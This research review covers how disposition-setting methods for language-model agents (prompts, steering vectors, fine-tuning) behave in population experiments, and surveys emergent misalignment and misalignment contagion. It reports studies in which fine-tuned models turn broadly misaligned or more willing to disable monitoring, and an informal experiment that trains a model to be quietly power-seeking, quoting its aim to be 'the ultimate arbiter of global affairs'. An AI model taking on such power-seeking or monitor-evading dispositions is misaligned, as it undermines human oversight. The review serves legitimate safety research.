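Researchers disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. Some argue that training strengthens a villainous persona the model already contains. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue instead that training breaks up the model's normal character without putting a coherent one in its place. They asked each model "Who are you?" 100 times. After most of the harmful fine-tunes, the models claimed many different identities and often named the wrong developer.

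*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) treats the effect as ordinary generalization from the training data. Before training, Li and colleagues measured how far the model's activations on each test prompt were from its average activations on the training prompts. After training, the model tended to give more harmful answers to the closer prompts (an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness). A model that was only prompted to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. They also found that the misalignment direction from one fine-tuned model can be useless for correcting another. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction cut the misalignment rate from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, but removing a direction taken from an insecure-code model instead raised the rate to 15.3 percent.

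An agent trained on games is likely to show its side effects most strongly in similar games, which is where the experimenter uses it, and least in an ordinary chat. A questionnaire in chat form could therefore miss them. Similarly, Betley and colleagues found that models they had fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer in a code format.

### A power-seeking fine-tune and its steering vector

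In an informal experiment, a researcher tried to make a model quietly power-seeking without making it openly misaligned. The training set had 6,000 examples of a Machiavellian persona, left after a language model filtered out the openly malicious ones. The researcher trained only two of the 64 layers in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, layers 41 and 53. A judge then scored the model's answers from 1 to 100 on both traits. The prompts covered topics such as planning in organizations, running a gaming guild and facing a shutdown.

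The tuned model averaged 54.4 for power-seeking and 46.4 for misalignment, while the untuned model scored low on both. The power-seeking extended beyond the workplace. For example, when asked how to make a quick buck, the tuned model recommended freelance work but added advice on becoming indispensable to followers.

The researcher concluded that power-seeking and misalignment are distinct, but the scores support only a partial separation, because 46 is not low and the two scales may not be comparable. The filter also removed open malice from the training data, so the relative rarity of such malice in the answers is weak evidence about whether the two traits are linked inside the model.

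The next step was to move the disposition into the untuned model. The researcher had both models answer the same prompts, averaged the activations over each model's answers at the two trained layers, and subtracted:

v = μ(fine-tuned) − μ(untuned)

Adding these vectors to the untuned model at α = 1 changed almost nothing. At α = 3, power-seeking rose sharply. At α = 5, the answers often switched between two voices. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the steered model first described wise leadership that serves the people, then explained how to keep power by controlling the narrative. The fine-tuned model gave a smoother answer in a single voice, proposing education reform and a basic income while also making itself "the ultimate arbiter of global affairs".

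The layers after 53 are the same in both models, so if training had shifted every activation by the same amount, adding the average shift at α = 1 would have roughly reproduced the fine-tuned model. It failed to, so the trained layers evidently respond to context. They may shift activations a lot where an answer offers a chance to gain influence and hardly at all elsewhere. A steering vector adds the same average shift at every word. Multiplying it by 5 makes the shift large enough at the important words but far too large at the others, which might explain the two voices.

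The researcher's method for computing the vector is also flawed. Each model read its own answers, so v contains differences between the texts as well as between the models. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, avoided this by running identical prompts through a model before and after insecure-code training. At a strength of 3, their vector made the untuned model misbehave more often than the fine-tuned one did, with fewer stray references to code. The vector seems to have transferred the broad side effect better than the narrow skill the training examples taught.

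Fine-tuning a model and steering with a vector taken from the fine-tuned model can produce the same disposition but different agents. If some power-seekers in a population are steered and others are fine-tuned, they are two types of agent, and each type needs its own manipulation check.

### Measuring traits that nobody targeted

A single score is not enough to measure side effects. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tunes with identical misalignment rates on the eight standard questions. In 68 percent of the pairs, at least one of the eight behaviors differed by more than 0.20 on the Δ scale. Training on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of zero across the models on the standard questions, but still raised discrimination by 0.18. For a population experiment, deception and flattery probably matter most because they affect what other agents believe.

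The measurements should include competence. Ministral-3-14B, the most affected model, also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, so some of its apparent dishonesty may just be mistakes.

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, show that steering can increase one antisocial trait without increasing another. They steered Llama-3.3-70B with three sparse-autoencoder features and gave it 12 short scenarios, with answers scored from 1 (kind) to 5 (ruthless). The average score rose from 1.38 to 2.15. The model became more willing to exploit a colleague's mistake, but its scores on the two items about deception stayed at 1.

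The scores on those two deception items could have changed. An agent that Berg and Lulla prompted to be Machiavellian averaged 4.83, and the highest possible average with both items at 1 is 4.33, so it must have scored above 1 on at least one of them. Their second deception test, in which the agent could lie to another player about payoffs, is less convincing. The agent's answers did not change even under the Machiavellian prompt, so the test may be unable to detect deceptiveness at all.

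Other features, chosen by searching their labels for words such as "narcissistic", raised the model's scores on a personality questionnaire but did not change its choices in the scenarios. Experimenters should therefore measure both intended effects and side effects by the decisions the model makes.

Stopping training early may help to limit side effects. Schreiber and Goldstein saved their models every few steps. In five of the seven training runs that ended in misalignment, the model had learned at least 90 percent of the coding task before misalignment became statistically detectable. Betley and colleagues were more doubtful about stopping early, because their model was still improving at the task when misalignment set in. An experimenter can save several versions of an agent and use the earliest one that passes the manipulation check, but that version may still be misaligned to a degree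 too small to detect.

### Control models

A fine-tuned agent can differ from the base model both because of the trait it was trained to have and because of fine-tuning itself. To separate these effects, the experimenter needs a control model trained in the same way on the same amount of data that doesn't teach the trait. Schreiber and Goldstein count only the difference between insecure-code and secure-code training as emergent misalignment, since even secure code made alignment somewhat worse. Domingues and colleagues matched 12 of their 13 datasets with controls that had the same prompts but good answers. Misalignment hardly rose in these controls, so the bad answers caused most of the misalignment, rather than fine-tuning itself.

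A control training set has to match the original in more than the number of examples. When Li and colleagues rewrote training sets from advice into code, or from code into advice, while keeping the content, misalignment fell by about half on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but that this was largely an artifact of differences in answer length. A control for a selfish agent should therefore be trained on the same games, with answers of the same format and length.

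Unrelated "neutral" data is a poorer choice because it can have effects of its own. Tagade and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 2,000 harmless examples before the harmful ones. Compared with harmful training alone, starting with correct financial or medical advice left the model less truthful but also less willing to disable its monitoring. General-knowledge questions had the opposite effect on both. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) makes the stronger claim that aligned data can itself cause misalignment.

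The base model also has tendencies of its own, which can persist through later training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch and added stories and articles about well-behaved AI to one model's training text. After identical later training, that model chose the misaligned action in 9 percent of test scenarios, compared with 34 percent for a model without the additions.

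In a group of N agents, the cleanest design replaces k base-model agents with trait-trained agents in some runs and control-trained agents in others. The trait's effect on the outcome Y is then Y_trait(k) − Y_control(k). Without the control runs, a change in Y could come from anything fine-tuning does to an agent.

### Training seeds

Two training runs on the same data can produce different agents. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-70B on insecure code lowered its alignment score by 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one seed and by 2.06 with the other. Only the larger drop was significant. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once and acknowledge that their error margins don't include variation between runs.

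Population experiments easily hide the problem, because all the modified agents usually share one adapter. Repeating the market a hundred times then gives a precise estimate for that adapter, not for the disposition. With m training seeds and n market runs for each, the variance of the average outcome is

σ_t²/m + σ_g²/(mn)

where σ_t is the spread between training seeds and σ_g the spread between runs of the market. Suppose both are 1. One seed with 100 runs gives a standard error of about 1.00, while five seeds with 20 runs each give 0.46 for the same number of runs. Betley and colleagues used five seeds in their study of how misalignment develops during training, as did Tagade and colleagues for the first stage of theirs.

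An experimenter could instead use adapters trained with different seeds in the same group. This also averages out the random effects of training, but it makes the modified agents less alike, which may itself change how the group behaves.

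## Larger populations and dispositions that shift during a run

Researchers who study groups of more than a few agents mostly still set dispositions by prompt. Their experiments show that a population design can reveal things such as thresholds and effects of group size, and they provide a baseline that steered or fine-tuned agents would have to improve on. They also suggest that an agent's disposition may change over a long run, which short games can miss.

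### Values in a town short of food

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, put 25 agents running on GPT-4o in a simulated town with three factories. (They are not the group that built an altruism vector from autoencoder features.) Each agent starts with 7 to 9 units of resources and uses up about one a day, so it can survive for roughly a week without income. The workers at a factory share its output equally, and each receives

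C / (n × [1 + exp(−0.3(n − 6))])

where C is the factory's capacity and n the number of workers. A factory with few workers produces little, and a crowded one has to divide its output among many.

The three capacities add up to 25 units a day, so the town can barely feed everyone. If the factories were equal and the agents spread out evenly, each agent would earn about 0.67 units a day and slowly starve. If the agents merged the three factories into one, 20 workers would each earn 1.23 units a day.

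Agents can also send messages, give resources away, spend them to raise a new resident, or attack. A successful attack removes the victim from the town and gives the attacker everything the victim owned. An attack on an equally rich agent succeeds half the time, and a failed attack has no penalty. A purely selfish agent therefore has good reason to attack every day, unless it fears revenge.

The values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic human values. For each value, GPT-4o wrote one short text that promotes it and one that rejects it, and the researchers added one of these to every agent's prompt. Each condition had three runs. The main outcome was the average population over a run divided by the starting population.

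Rejecting benevolence or security made the population collapse quickly. Promoting power or stimulation (a taste for novelty and risk) kept it small. Rejecting tradition led to a brief boom, and conformity made almost no difference.

Zhang and colleagues show the size of these effects mainly in graphs, but they report numbers for a related measure. They started towns with between 3 and 33 agents, gave half the agents a value prompt, and estimated how much the population tends to grow or shrink at each size. A town usually has a stable size that it returns to after small losses, and a lower threshold below which it dies out. The difference between the two is roughly the number of residents the town can lose and still recover.

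| Half of the agents... | Residents the town can lose |
|---|---|
| have no value prompt | 19.0 |
| reject benevolence | 5.4 |
| reject power | 11.2 |
| reject tradition | 21.4 |

The results for power show why it helps to test a trait in both directions. Promoting power harmed the town, but so did rejecting it, apparently because agents that insisted on equality had little interest in expansion. Whether a trait appears harmful also depends on which outcome is measured. Promoting tradition slightly reduced the population but made the distribution of resources more equal (from 0.5 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect equality).

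Zhang and colleagues looked for thresholds by varying the share of agents with a value prompt from 0 to 100 percent in five steps, in towns that started with 15 agents. The sharp change for rejecting benevolence is at about 25 percent in the main text but nearer 50 percent in the appendix. Three runs per step are too few to tell which is right. If the prompt had no effect and every town had an even chance of collapse, two neighboring steps would still differ by at least two collapses out of three in 22 percent of comparisons. A difference that large could easily look like a tipping point. More runs would have been expensive, since each used about 4 million tokens.

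The manipulation check was a questionnaire scored from 1 to 6. GPT-4o scored 5.5 for benevolence without a value prompt, 5.9 when prompted to value it and 1.2 when prompted to reject it. The promoting prompt could raise the score by at most 0.5, so a comparison of the two prompts mostly measures the loss of benevolence. The researchers also checked whether related values moved in the directions that Schwartz's theory predicts. Between 47 and 48 percent of them did, which is no better than the roughly 50 percent expected from random movement, although the paper calls it high. The prompts evidently changed other values too, but not in the pattern found among people.

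The agents' prompt also contains an instruction, in capital letters, not to act out of character, and its sample messages include an invitation to join an attack. Agents told to ignore others' well-being may therefore just be following the prompt when they betray their neighbors. Steering would let researchers give every agent the same neutral prompt. The town would still be harsh, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so benevolence probably matters more there than in a place with enough food or with police.

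### How a stubborn minority tips a group

Thresholds are easier to study when agents only have to choose between two opinions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues used groups of 50 agents in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026). At each step, one agent saw a list of all the other agents' opinions and stated which opinion it supported. It had no memory and did not see its own earlier choice. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, such as renewable energy versus fossil fuels, or cats versus dogs.

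Let m be the share of agents that support opinion A minus the share that support B. In almost every case, one curve described the probability that an agent chooses A:

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number β measures conformity, and h measures the model's own leaning toward A. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, for example, an agent behaves as follows:

| Visible support for A | 95% | 50% | 40% | 5% |
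|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent chooses A | 98% | 60% | 40% | 4% |

The model is biased toward A, since an agent that sees an even split chooses A 60 percent of the time. Support for A tends to grow until nearly everyone chooses it when it is above 40 percent, but below that level it tends to shrink until nearly everyone chooses B, despite the model's bias.

Now suppose all 50 agents support A, and an experimenter adds 15 stubborn agents that always support B. The regular agents see 77 percent support for A, so about 93 percent of them choose it. This lowers the support they see, so their own support keeps falling, to 89 percent, then 87, and eventually about 3. With only 13 stubborn agents, support among the regular agents would stop falling at about 88 percent, apart from chance fluctuations, and the group would not flip to B.

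When the stubborn agents leave, the group stays with B, because each remaining agent still sees almost everyone else supporting B. The minority's effect persists in the group's current opinions, even though no agent remembers the minority. Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis. For example, a magnet can stay magnetized after the external field is removed.

A group can stay in the opposite state only if conformity is strong enough relative to the leaning. De Marzo and colleagues derive the condition that β is above 1 and

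|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

With β = 2, the leaning must be smaller than about 0.27. This held for more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent for a Gemini model and about 30 percent for GPT-5 mini. The researchers also started groups with 95 percent of agents on the side the model disfavors, and the formula correctly distinguished the groups that stayed there from those that returned.

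De Marzo and colleagues report that in some cases a minority of fewer than 10 percent of agents was enough to change the opinion of groups of 50 or more. Their main example, which used Gemma, took a much larger minority. There, 35 stubborn agents, 41 percent of the combined group, permanently changed the opinion of 50 regular ones from gender self-identification to classification by biological sex. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents changed the group's opinion only while they were present.

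The paper places the smallest thresholds deep inside the region where both states can last, but its formula puts them near the edge. With almost no leaning (h = 0.01), overturning the majority would take about 17 stubborn agents at β = 3 but only 3 at β = 1.2. Strong conformity protects the existing majority as well as the new one. At β = 1.2 the majority is so loose that chance alone could overturn it, so an experimenter would need comparison runs without stubborn agents.

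"Misalignment" here means only that a group supports the opinion its model disfavors, which need not be harmful. The agents also don't exchange arguments, and an agent that remembered its own position might be harder to move. The result still matters for population experiments because, if the outcome depends on the past, Y(k) can have two values for the same number of modified agents. An experimenter who starts every run from the same state will see only one of them, so it's safer to start some runs from each side.

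The stubborn agents were fixed programs. A steered agent would probably be less reliable, since it might give in when surrounded by opponents. Measuring its whole curve P(m) before the group experiment would show whether steering changed the agent's leaning, its conformity or both. Asking a single agent for its opinion shows only the leaning.

### The same agents in groups of different sizes

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) varied only the number of agents. In their naming game, two randomly chosen agents each say one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters and never sees the group as a whole.

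An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five encounters can have only 1,365 different memories. Flint and colleagues extracted each model's word probabilities for every memory into a table and ran the simulations from it, which allowed groups of more than 10,000 agents. They checked the table against live model calls and found close agreement.

The outcome became more predictable in larger groups. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63 to 72, 98 and then 100 percent as the group grew. A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but they average out in a large one, so even a slight tendency in how agents respond to their memories decides the outcome every time.

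The population size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words. Size could also reverse the result. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". An agent's first choice is a poor guide to what its group will choose. With the words "her" and "his", models with nearly identical first choices produced groups that settled on opposite words.

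A population experiment with ten agents can miss an effect of a disposition that would decide the outcome among a thousand. It can also exaggerate the role of luck. Repeating the experiment at two or three population sizes, with the same share of modified agents, would show whether the result depends on size.

In some games the payoffs change with group size. Willis and colleagues used a public goods game in which the program doubles every contribution and divides it among all players. A player who contributes a dollar gets 50 cents of it back in a group of four, but about 3 cents in a group of 64. Three models wrote strategies under either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" prompt and translated them into code. Because running the code requires no further model calls, the researchers could run 200 games for every mix of Collective and Selfish strategies, in groups of up to 256. With Claude and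 GPT strategies, total earnings collapsed once the Collective share fell to around 40 percent, while Gemini's Selfish strategies still cooperated enough to keep earnings fairly high.

Adding cooperative agents does not always help the group. In another of the games, everyone benefits if at least half of the players pay to prevent a disaster, and further payments are wasted. Groups did best when about half of their members had Collective strategies, and worse when nearly all did.

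### Personality as the variable

A population with simple dispositions can be described by counting the agents of each type, but personality traits come in degrees. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) describes a population by the average of each Big Five trait and by how much the agents vary around it. Most of the 991 runs had 100 agents, who posted and replied on a simulated social network for 30 rounds. The prompt described each trait at one of nine levels. The agents regularly answered private questions about their views on topics such as gun control, on a scale from −3 to 3.

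In the main model, Llama-3.1-8B, the amount of variation mattered most. These are the differences from a baseline population with medium variation:

| Population | Variance of opinions | Share of replies across the divide |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.26 | 16.5% |
| Little variation | −0.77 | −12.3 points |
| Much variation | +0.32 | +1.8 points |
| High agreeableness | −0.47 | −11.3 points |

The agreeable agents' opinions moved closer together but also further from the neutral point. The agents rarely replied to anyone on the other side, even though there were thousands of pairs of agents with opposing views.

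Traits also changed each other's effects. Among disagreeable agents, raising openness increased the variance of opinions from 0.53 to 1.38, but among agreeable ones it reduced the variance from 0.97 to 0.44. An experiment that varied only openness could therefore have found either effect, depending on how agreeable its agents were. The pattern appeared in three of the four models that passed the manipulation check, but not in Qwen2.5-7B, which also showed no effect of variation.

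As in the pricing market, a high correlation in the manipulation check did not mean a large effect. In Llama-3.2-3B, agents prompted to be more agreeable almost always scored higher on a 120-item questionnaire (a rank correlation of 0.96). But the lowest and highest levels differed by only 0.71 points on a five-point scale, compared with 3.06 in the main model, and changing the population's personalities had hardly any effect. Bin Tareaf excluded this model under a rule about the size of the difference, but he added that rule only after seeing this case.

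### Weighting types to match people

An experimenter who wants to learn about people must also decide how common each disposition should be. Bin Tareaf built one population from the averages and standard deviations of the scores of 320,128 people who took the same personality questionnaire. It was the most insular of the populations tested, with about 3 percent of replies crossing the divide.

This doesn't show that human societies are so insular. The respondents were volunteers, and averages and standard deviations don't show how traits correlate within a person. Bin Tareaf also converted the human scores directly into trait levels for the prompts, but an agent prompted at 70 percent agreeableness may not score 70 percent on the questionnaire. It would be better to adjust the prompts or steering strengths until the agents' questionnaire scores have the same distribution as the human scores.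 For a game with money, it would be better still to match the agents' decisions to human decisions.

Another possible basis is social value orientation, which psychologists measure by having people divide money between themselves and someone else. It sorts people into types such as prosocial, individualistic and competitive. An experimenter could build an agent for each type and weight the types by their frequency among people. If agents decide alone, the weighted average is

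Y = Σ wₜYₜ

where wₜ is the share of people of type t and Yₜ the average decision of agents of that type.

This formula can fail for groups. In the earlier example of ten agents, the base-model agents start to share once four others do. If 30 percent of people are sharers, weighting the results from a group of ten sharers, where all ten share, and a group without sharers, where nobody does, gives an average of 3 agents who share. But if the experimenter fills each group at random, giving each agent a 30 percent chance of being a sharer, 35 percent of groups will contain at least four sharers. Everyone shares in those groups, which raises the average over all groups to 4.9. The experimenter therefore has to use the weights to choose who enters each group, because weighting the results afterwards can't add the interaction between types.

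### Agents that change while they play

All of these designs assume that an agent keeps the disposition it was given. Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*. Three agents played five rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or one of two related games, and could talk before each decision. In one setting, all three had a default prompt. In the other, one had the default prompt, one was told to value cooperation and the well-being of others, and one was told to win by any means, including lying.

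The researchers gave the default agent yes-or-no questionnaires on 12 traits before and after the game. Over more than 3,500 games, they compared four models. The table gives the changes in two traits, in percentage points:

| | All default | Mixed players | Mixed, prompt repeated | Mixed, prompt and traits repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreeableness** | | | | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −17 | −32 | −46 | −6 |
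| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −9 | −15 | −29 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +4 | +3 | −9 | +7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Machiavellianism** | | | | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +6 | +36 | +45 | +4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +25 | +38 | −2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −9 | −8 | +7 | −19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 | +2 | +1 |

The first column shows drift without any malicious player, so competition alone can change how an agent answers. The second column adds the effect of being in a mixed group. The increases in four antisocial traits were on average 25 points larger in mixed groups for Llama and about 9 points larger for DeepSeek. Qwen and gpt-oss changed much less, so contagion is not a general property of language models.

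Repeating the system prompt before every turn often made matters worse. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the prompt leaving out most of the model's character, such as its agreeableness, so that repetition doesn't reinforce it. A simpler explanation is that the default prompt begins "You are a competitive game player", and repeating this before every turn could well make an agent more competitive. Repeating a prompt that asks for generosity might help, but Chang and colleagues did not test this because they measured only the default agent.

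The remedy, steering with implicit traits, uses text rather than activations. Before the game, the agent answers the questionnaires, and every trait that scores above 85 percent counts as part of its character. During the game, the program repeats the system prompt and adds statements from those questionnaires, for example that it is important to treat others with kindness. This removed most of the drift in Llama and DeepSeek.

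However, the final test came from the same questionnaires as the reminders. An agent that has just read that it believes in kindness will probably agree with similar statements, whatever it does in the game. The trait scores do not show whether the default agents defected more as they drifted, or less with the remedy. What agents say and what they decide may change independently, as with Sun and Zhang's forgiving agents.

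An agent's decisions can also change without a change in its disposition. An agent that cooperates until someone cheats it may have followed the same rule throughout. To tell the difference, an experimenter could copy the agent mid-run, with its whole conversation, and have the copy play a Dictator Game with a stranger. If the copy gives less than the agent did at the start, it has become less generous toward people who never harmed it. Using a copy also keeps the test out of the original agent's memory. Bin Tareaf's private questions, by contrast, reminded agents of their last answer and of the average opinion in the posts they had seen. Removing these reminders changed the direction of 7 of 36 effects, although the main ones remained.

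### Which composition produced the result?

If dispositions drift, the number of generous agents at the start may be quite different from the number present when the outcome is determined. If each of ten generous agents has a 5 percent chance of losing its generosity in every round, fewer than four on average are still generous after 20 rounds. If cooperation then breaks down, it would be wrong to report that "ten generous agents failed to cooperate."

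The comparison between starting compositions is still valid. When patients stop taking a drug during a trial, medical researchers often compare the groups as originally assigned, which measures the effect of prescribing the drug, not of taking it. Similarly, a population experiment with drift measures the effect of starting with k generous agents. To learn about a group that contains k generous agents throughout, the experimenter has to track dispositions during the run or keep them from changing.

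A population's composition can also change when no agent's disposition does. In the town with three factories, attacks and starvation remove residents, and survivors raise new ones. If agents without benevolence kill benevolent ones, the benevolent share shrinks, and a population that started half benevolent may have hardly any benevolent agents left when it collapses.

Owners can replace their agents, too. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and prompt of anyone whose agent earned more. After many generations, these were the results in groups of 4 and 64:

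| Game | Collective agents, groups of 4 | Groups of 64 | Earnings, groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Disaster prevention | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Earnings are on a scale from 0 percent, the lowest possible total, to 100 percent, the highest. In small groups, some Collective agents meet only others like themselves and do well enough for users to copy them. In large groups, Collective agents almost never meet only each other, and Selfish agents take over. The starting shares of the two types hardly affect this result, since imitation determines where the population ends up.

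The strategies in that study were fixed code, so individual agents could not drift. This makes code a useful comparison for conversational agents. If a group of language models behaves differently from a group running strategies that the same models wrote in advance, something in the conversation may have caused the difference.

### Would steering or fine-tuning hold better?

There is no direct evidence on whether prompted or fine-tuned personalities last better during a run. Bin Tareaf planned to compare the two but dropped the comparison after the prompts passed a questionnaire check. That check took place before the runs, so it could not show how well the personalities lasted.

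A prompt's effect may weaken over a long run. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work that found models pay less attention to the system prompt as a conversation grows. A steering vector does not have this problem, because the code adds it with the same strength at the thousandth word as at the first. Nor does an adapter, because it remains in the weights.

But an agent's behavior can change even when the steering or fine-tuning stays constant. The default agents' agreeableness came from training, not from their prompt, but in Llama it fell by 17 points after five rounds with other default agents. The models' own leanings in De Marzo and colleagues' groups also came from training, and a visible majority could override them. Fine-tuned dispositions may weaken or be overridden in the same way. A steered agent also reads its own steered text, so a small early distortion could grow over a long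 conversation.

A fair test would create the same disposition with a prompt, a steering vector and an adapter, and adjust all three until the agents give equal amounts in a Dictator Game. The agents would then play many rounds against the same set of hostile, neutral and friendly programs. At regular intervals, copies of each agent would play the Dictator Game again with a stranger. The best method for long experiments would be the one that kept the gifts closest to their starting level without making the agents worse at following the rules.

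## Validity: what an engineered population can show

Suppose cooperation in a group of ten agents collapses whenever four of them are selfish. This could be a finding about AI agents, such as a warning to companies that plan to let their agents share a resource, or a finding about people, with the agents as stand-ins. The same runs can be good evidence about AI agents but almost no evidence about people.

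To support a claim about AI agents, an experimenter has to show that the manipulation changed the named disposition, that the result recurs in fresh runs, and that it holds for every model and setting the claim covers. A claim about people also requires a comparison with data on people. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) calls for such simulations to have operational validity, meaning that their output is accurate enough for their purpose in the situations they are meant for. For example, a simulation meant to predict whether prices rise has to reproduce sellers' reactions to a rival's price accurately, but not their small talk.

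Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that a claim should be no stronger than the robustness checks behind it. The standard they propose is lowest for studies that only suggest hypotheses, higher for those that explain why an outcome occurs, and highest for those that evaluate a policy. Most experiments with directed agents belong in the middle category, because they attribute a group's outcome to a disposition.

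According to *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulation studies, whether setting the agents' disposition decides the outcome in advance depends on the research question. Making most agents selfish would spoil a study of how much agents cooperate in general, but not a study of how selfish agents behave. In a mixed group, the unmodified agents are the most informative because the experimenter did not set their behavior.

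### Changing one attribute changes others

When a researcher changes one fact about a simulated person's situation, the model may also change facts the researcher left unstated. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulate a customer looking at one of 40 grocery products. They tried 11 prices, from zero to twice the usual price, and asked the model to fill in missing details. At higher prices, it filled in a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for the competing product and a later expiration date.

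The simulated purchases were implausible too. In a similar survey of about 1,000 people, willingness to buy a product fell as its price rose. The simulated customers' willingness first rose with the price and then fell.

The model's assumptions would be sensible in a real shop, where a high price often means other prices are high too, but they are wrong if a researcher picked the price at random. In causal notation, the researcher wants P(Y | do(D)), the probability of a purchase Y when someone sets the price to D. The model may instead give P(Y | D), the probability of a purchase when the price happens to be D. The prompt does not specify which probability the researcher wants, and models learn mostly from text about prices that were not set at random.

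Suppose a $1 increase in a product's price lowers the chance of a purchase by 10 percentage points, and a $1 increase in the competitor's price raises it by 8. If the model responds as though the competitor's price rises by 75 cents for every dollar added to the product's, the simulated drop is only 10 − 0.75 × 8 = 4 points.

Random assignment keeps price independent of a human shopper's history, because that history exists before the researcher draws a price. The model makes up a simulated shopper's history after reading the price, so the history can depend on the price.

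Adding details to the prompt helps only up to a point. When Gui and Toubia stated the price of a product competing with Coca-Cola, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more. Real shoppers pay less attention to such comparisons. In another test, adding customer characteristics first reduced the error and then increased it.

Gui and Toubia propose telling the model that the price is random and what range it comes from. This reduced the error in every model they tested, by between 1 and more than 60 percent. However, their new prompt also asked the model to act as an expert predicting customers' behavior instead of as a customer, so part of the improvement may come from the change of role. Testing a prompt that keeps the customer role and adds only that the price is random would separate the effect of that information from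 the effect of the role.

Fine-tuning on people's survey answers helped much more. For kinds of products left out of the training, GPT-4o-mini's average error in the probability of a purchase fell from 53 percentage points to 13, and to 11 when the prompts also described the experiment.

Dispositions raise the same problem. An agent told "you are generous" may also assume that it is rich or among friends, and either assumption could make it give more. Steering avoids this at the moment of decision because every agent gets the same prompt. But experimenters usually build the vector from contrasting prompts, and the model can make the same kind of assumption when it processes them. If it assumes that a generous person is rich, the vector will partly encode wealth, and this hidden variable is harder to notice in a vector than in a prompt.

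Fine-tuning avoids the problem only if the training data break the association. The survey answers broke it for prices because real people had faced randomly drawn prices. Filtering training games against rival motives breaks it for the motives on the experimenter's list, but emergent misalignment shows that training can also change traits that appear nowhere in the examples.

Randomly choosing which agents to steer doesn't remove the hidden variable, because it comes with the vector. To check for it, an experimenter could use Gui and Toubia's fill-in-the-blank questions to ask steered and unsteered agents how much money they have, who the other players are and how much the points are worth. If the answers differ, the vector carries more than the intended disposition. It also helps to produce the disposition in two ways, such as with a vector and an adapter, because they are less likely to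 share a side effect, although an association in the base model could affect both.

### A hundred copies are not a hundred observations

Agents in the same run read one another's messages and react to the same events, so their outcomes are correlated. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two agents in a run, and σ² the variance of a single agent's outcome. The average over n agents then has variance

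(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Independent agents would give σ²/n, so the run contains as much information as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. This is the effective sample size. With 100 agents and ρ = 0.1, it is 100 / 10.9, or about 9.

| ρ | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

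A single run's effective sample size stays below 1/ρ no matter how many agents it has, where ρ is the correlation between outcomes of agents in the same run. Adding runs therefore increases the effective sample size far more than adding agents to a run. At ρ = 0.1, one run with 300 agents is equivalent to about 10 independent observations, while 30 runs with ten agents each are equivalent to about 158.

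The formula is useful for planning, but an experimenter can't estimate ρ from a single run. The formula also assumes that all pairs of agents are equally correlated, which is wrong if some pairs talk more than others. It is usually simpler to calculate one number per run, such as the share of agents that cooperated, and treat each run as one observation. Ye and colleagues did this with 30 runs per condition. But Larooij and Törnberg report in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, the published version of their review, that most of the 35 studies they examined relied on a single run.

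More runs don't remove errors that all copies share. If the base model misreads the payoffs, it does so in every run. This shifts all the results in the same direction, so researchers can't detect the error from the spread between them. A hundred people would make different mistakes, which would partly cancel out.

Copies also vary less than people. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which players ask for 11 to 20 points and receive them, plus 20 more if they asked for exactly one less than their opponent. People's choices vary widely, with a median of 17, but language models almost always ask for 19 or 20. In *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026), the agents' responses varied 20 to 300 times less than people's, even though the sizes of the main effects closely tracked human data (r = 0.915). *LLM-Based Social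 Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes this low variation as a tendency to act like an "average persona".

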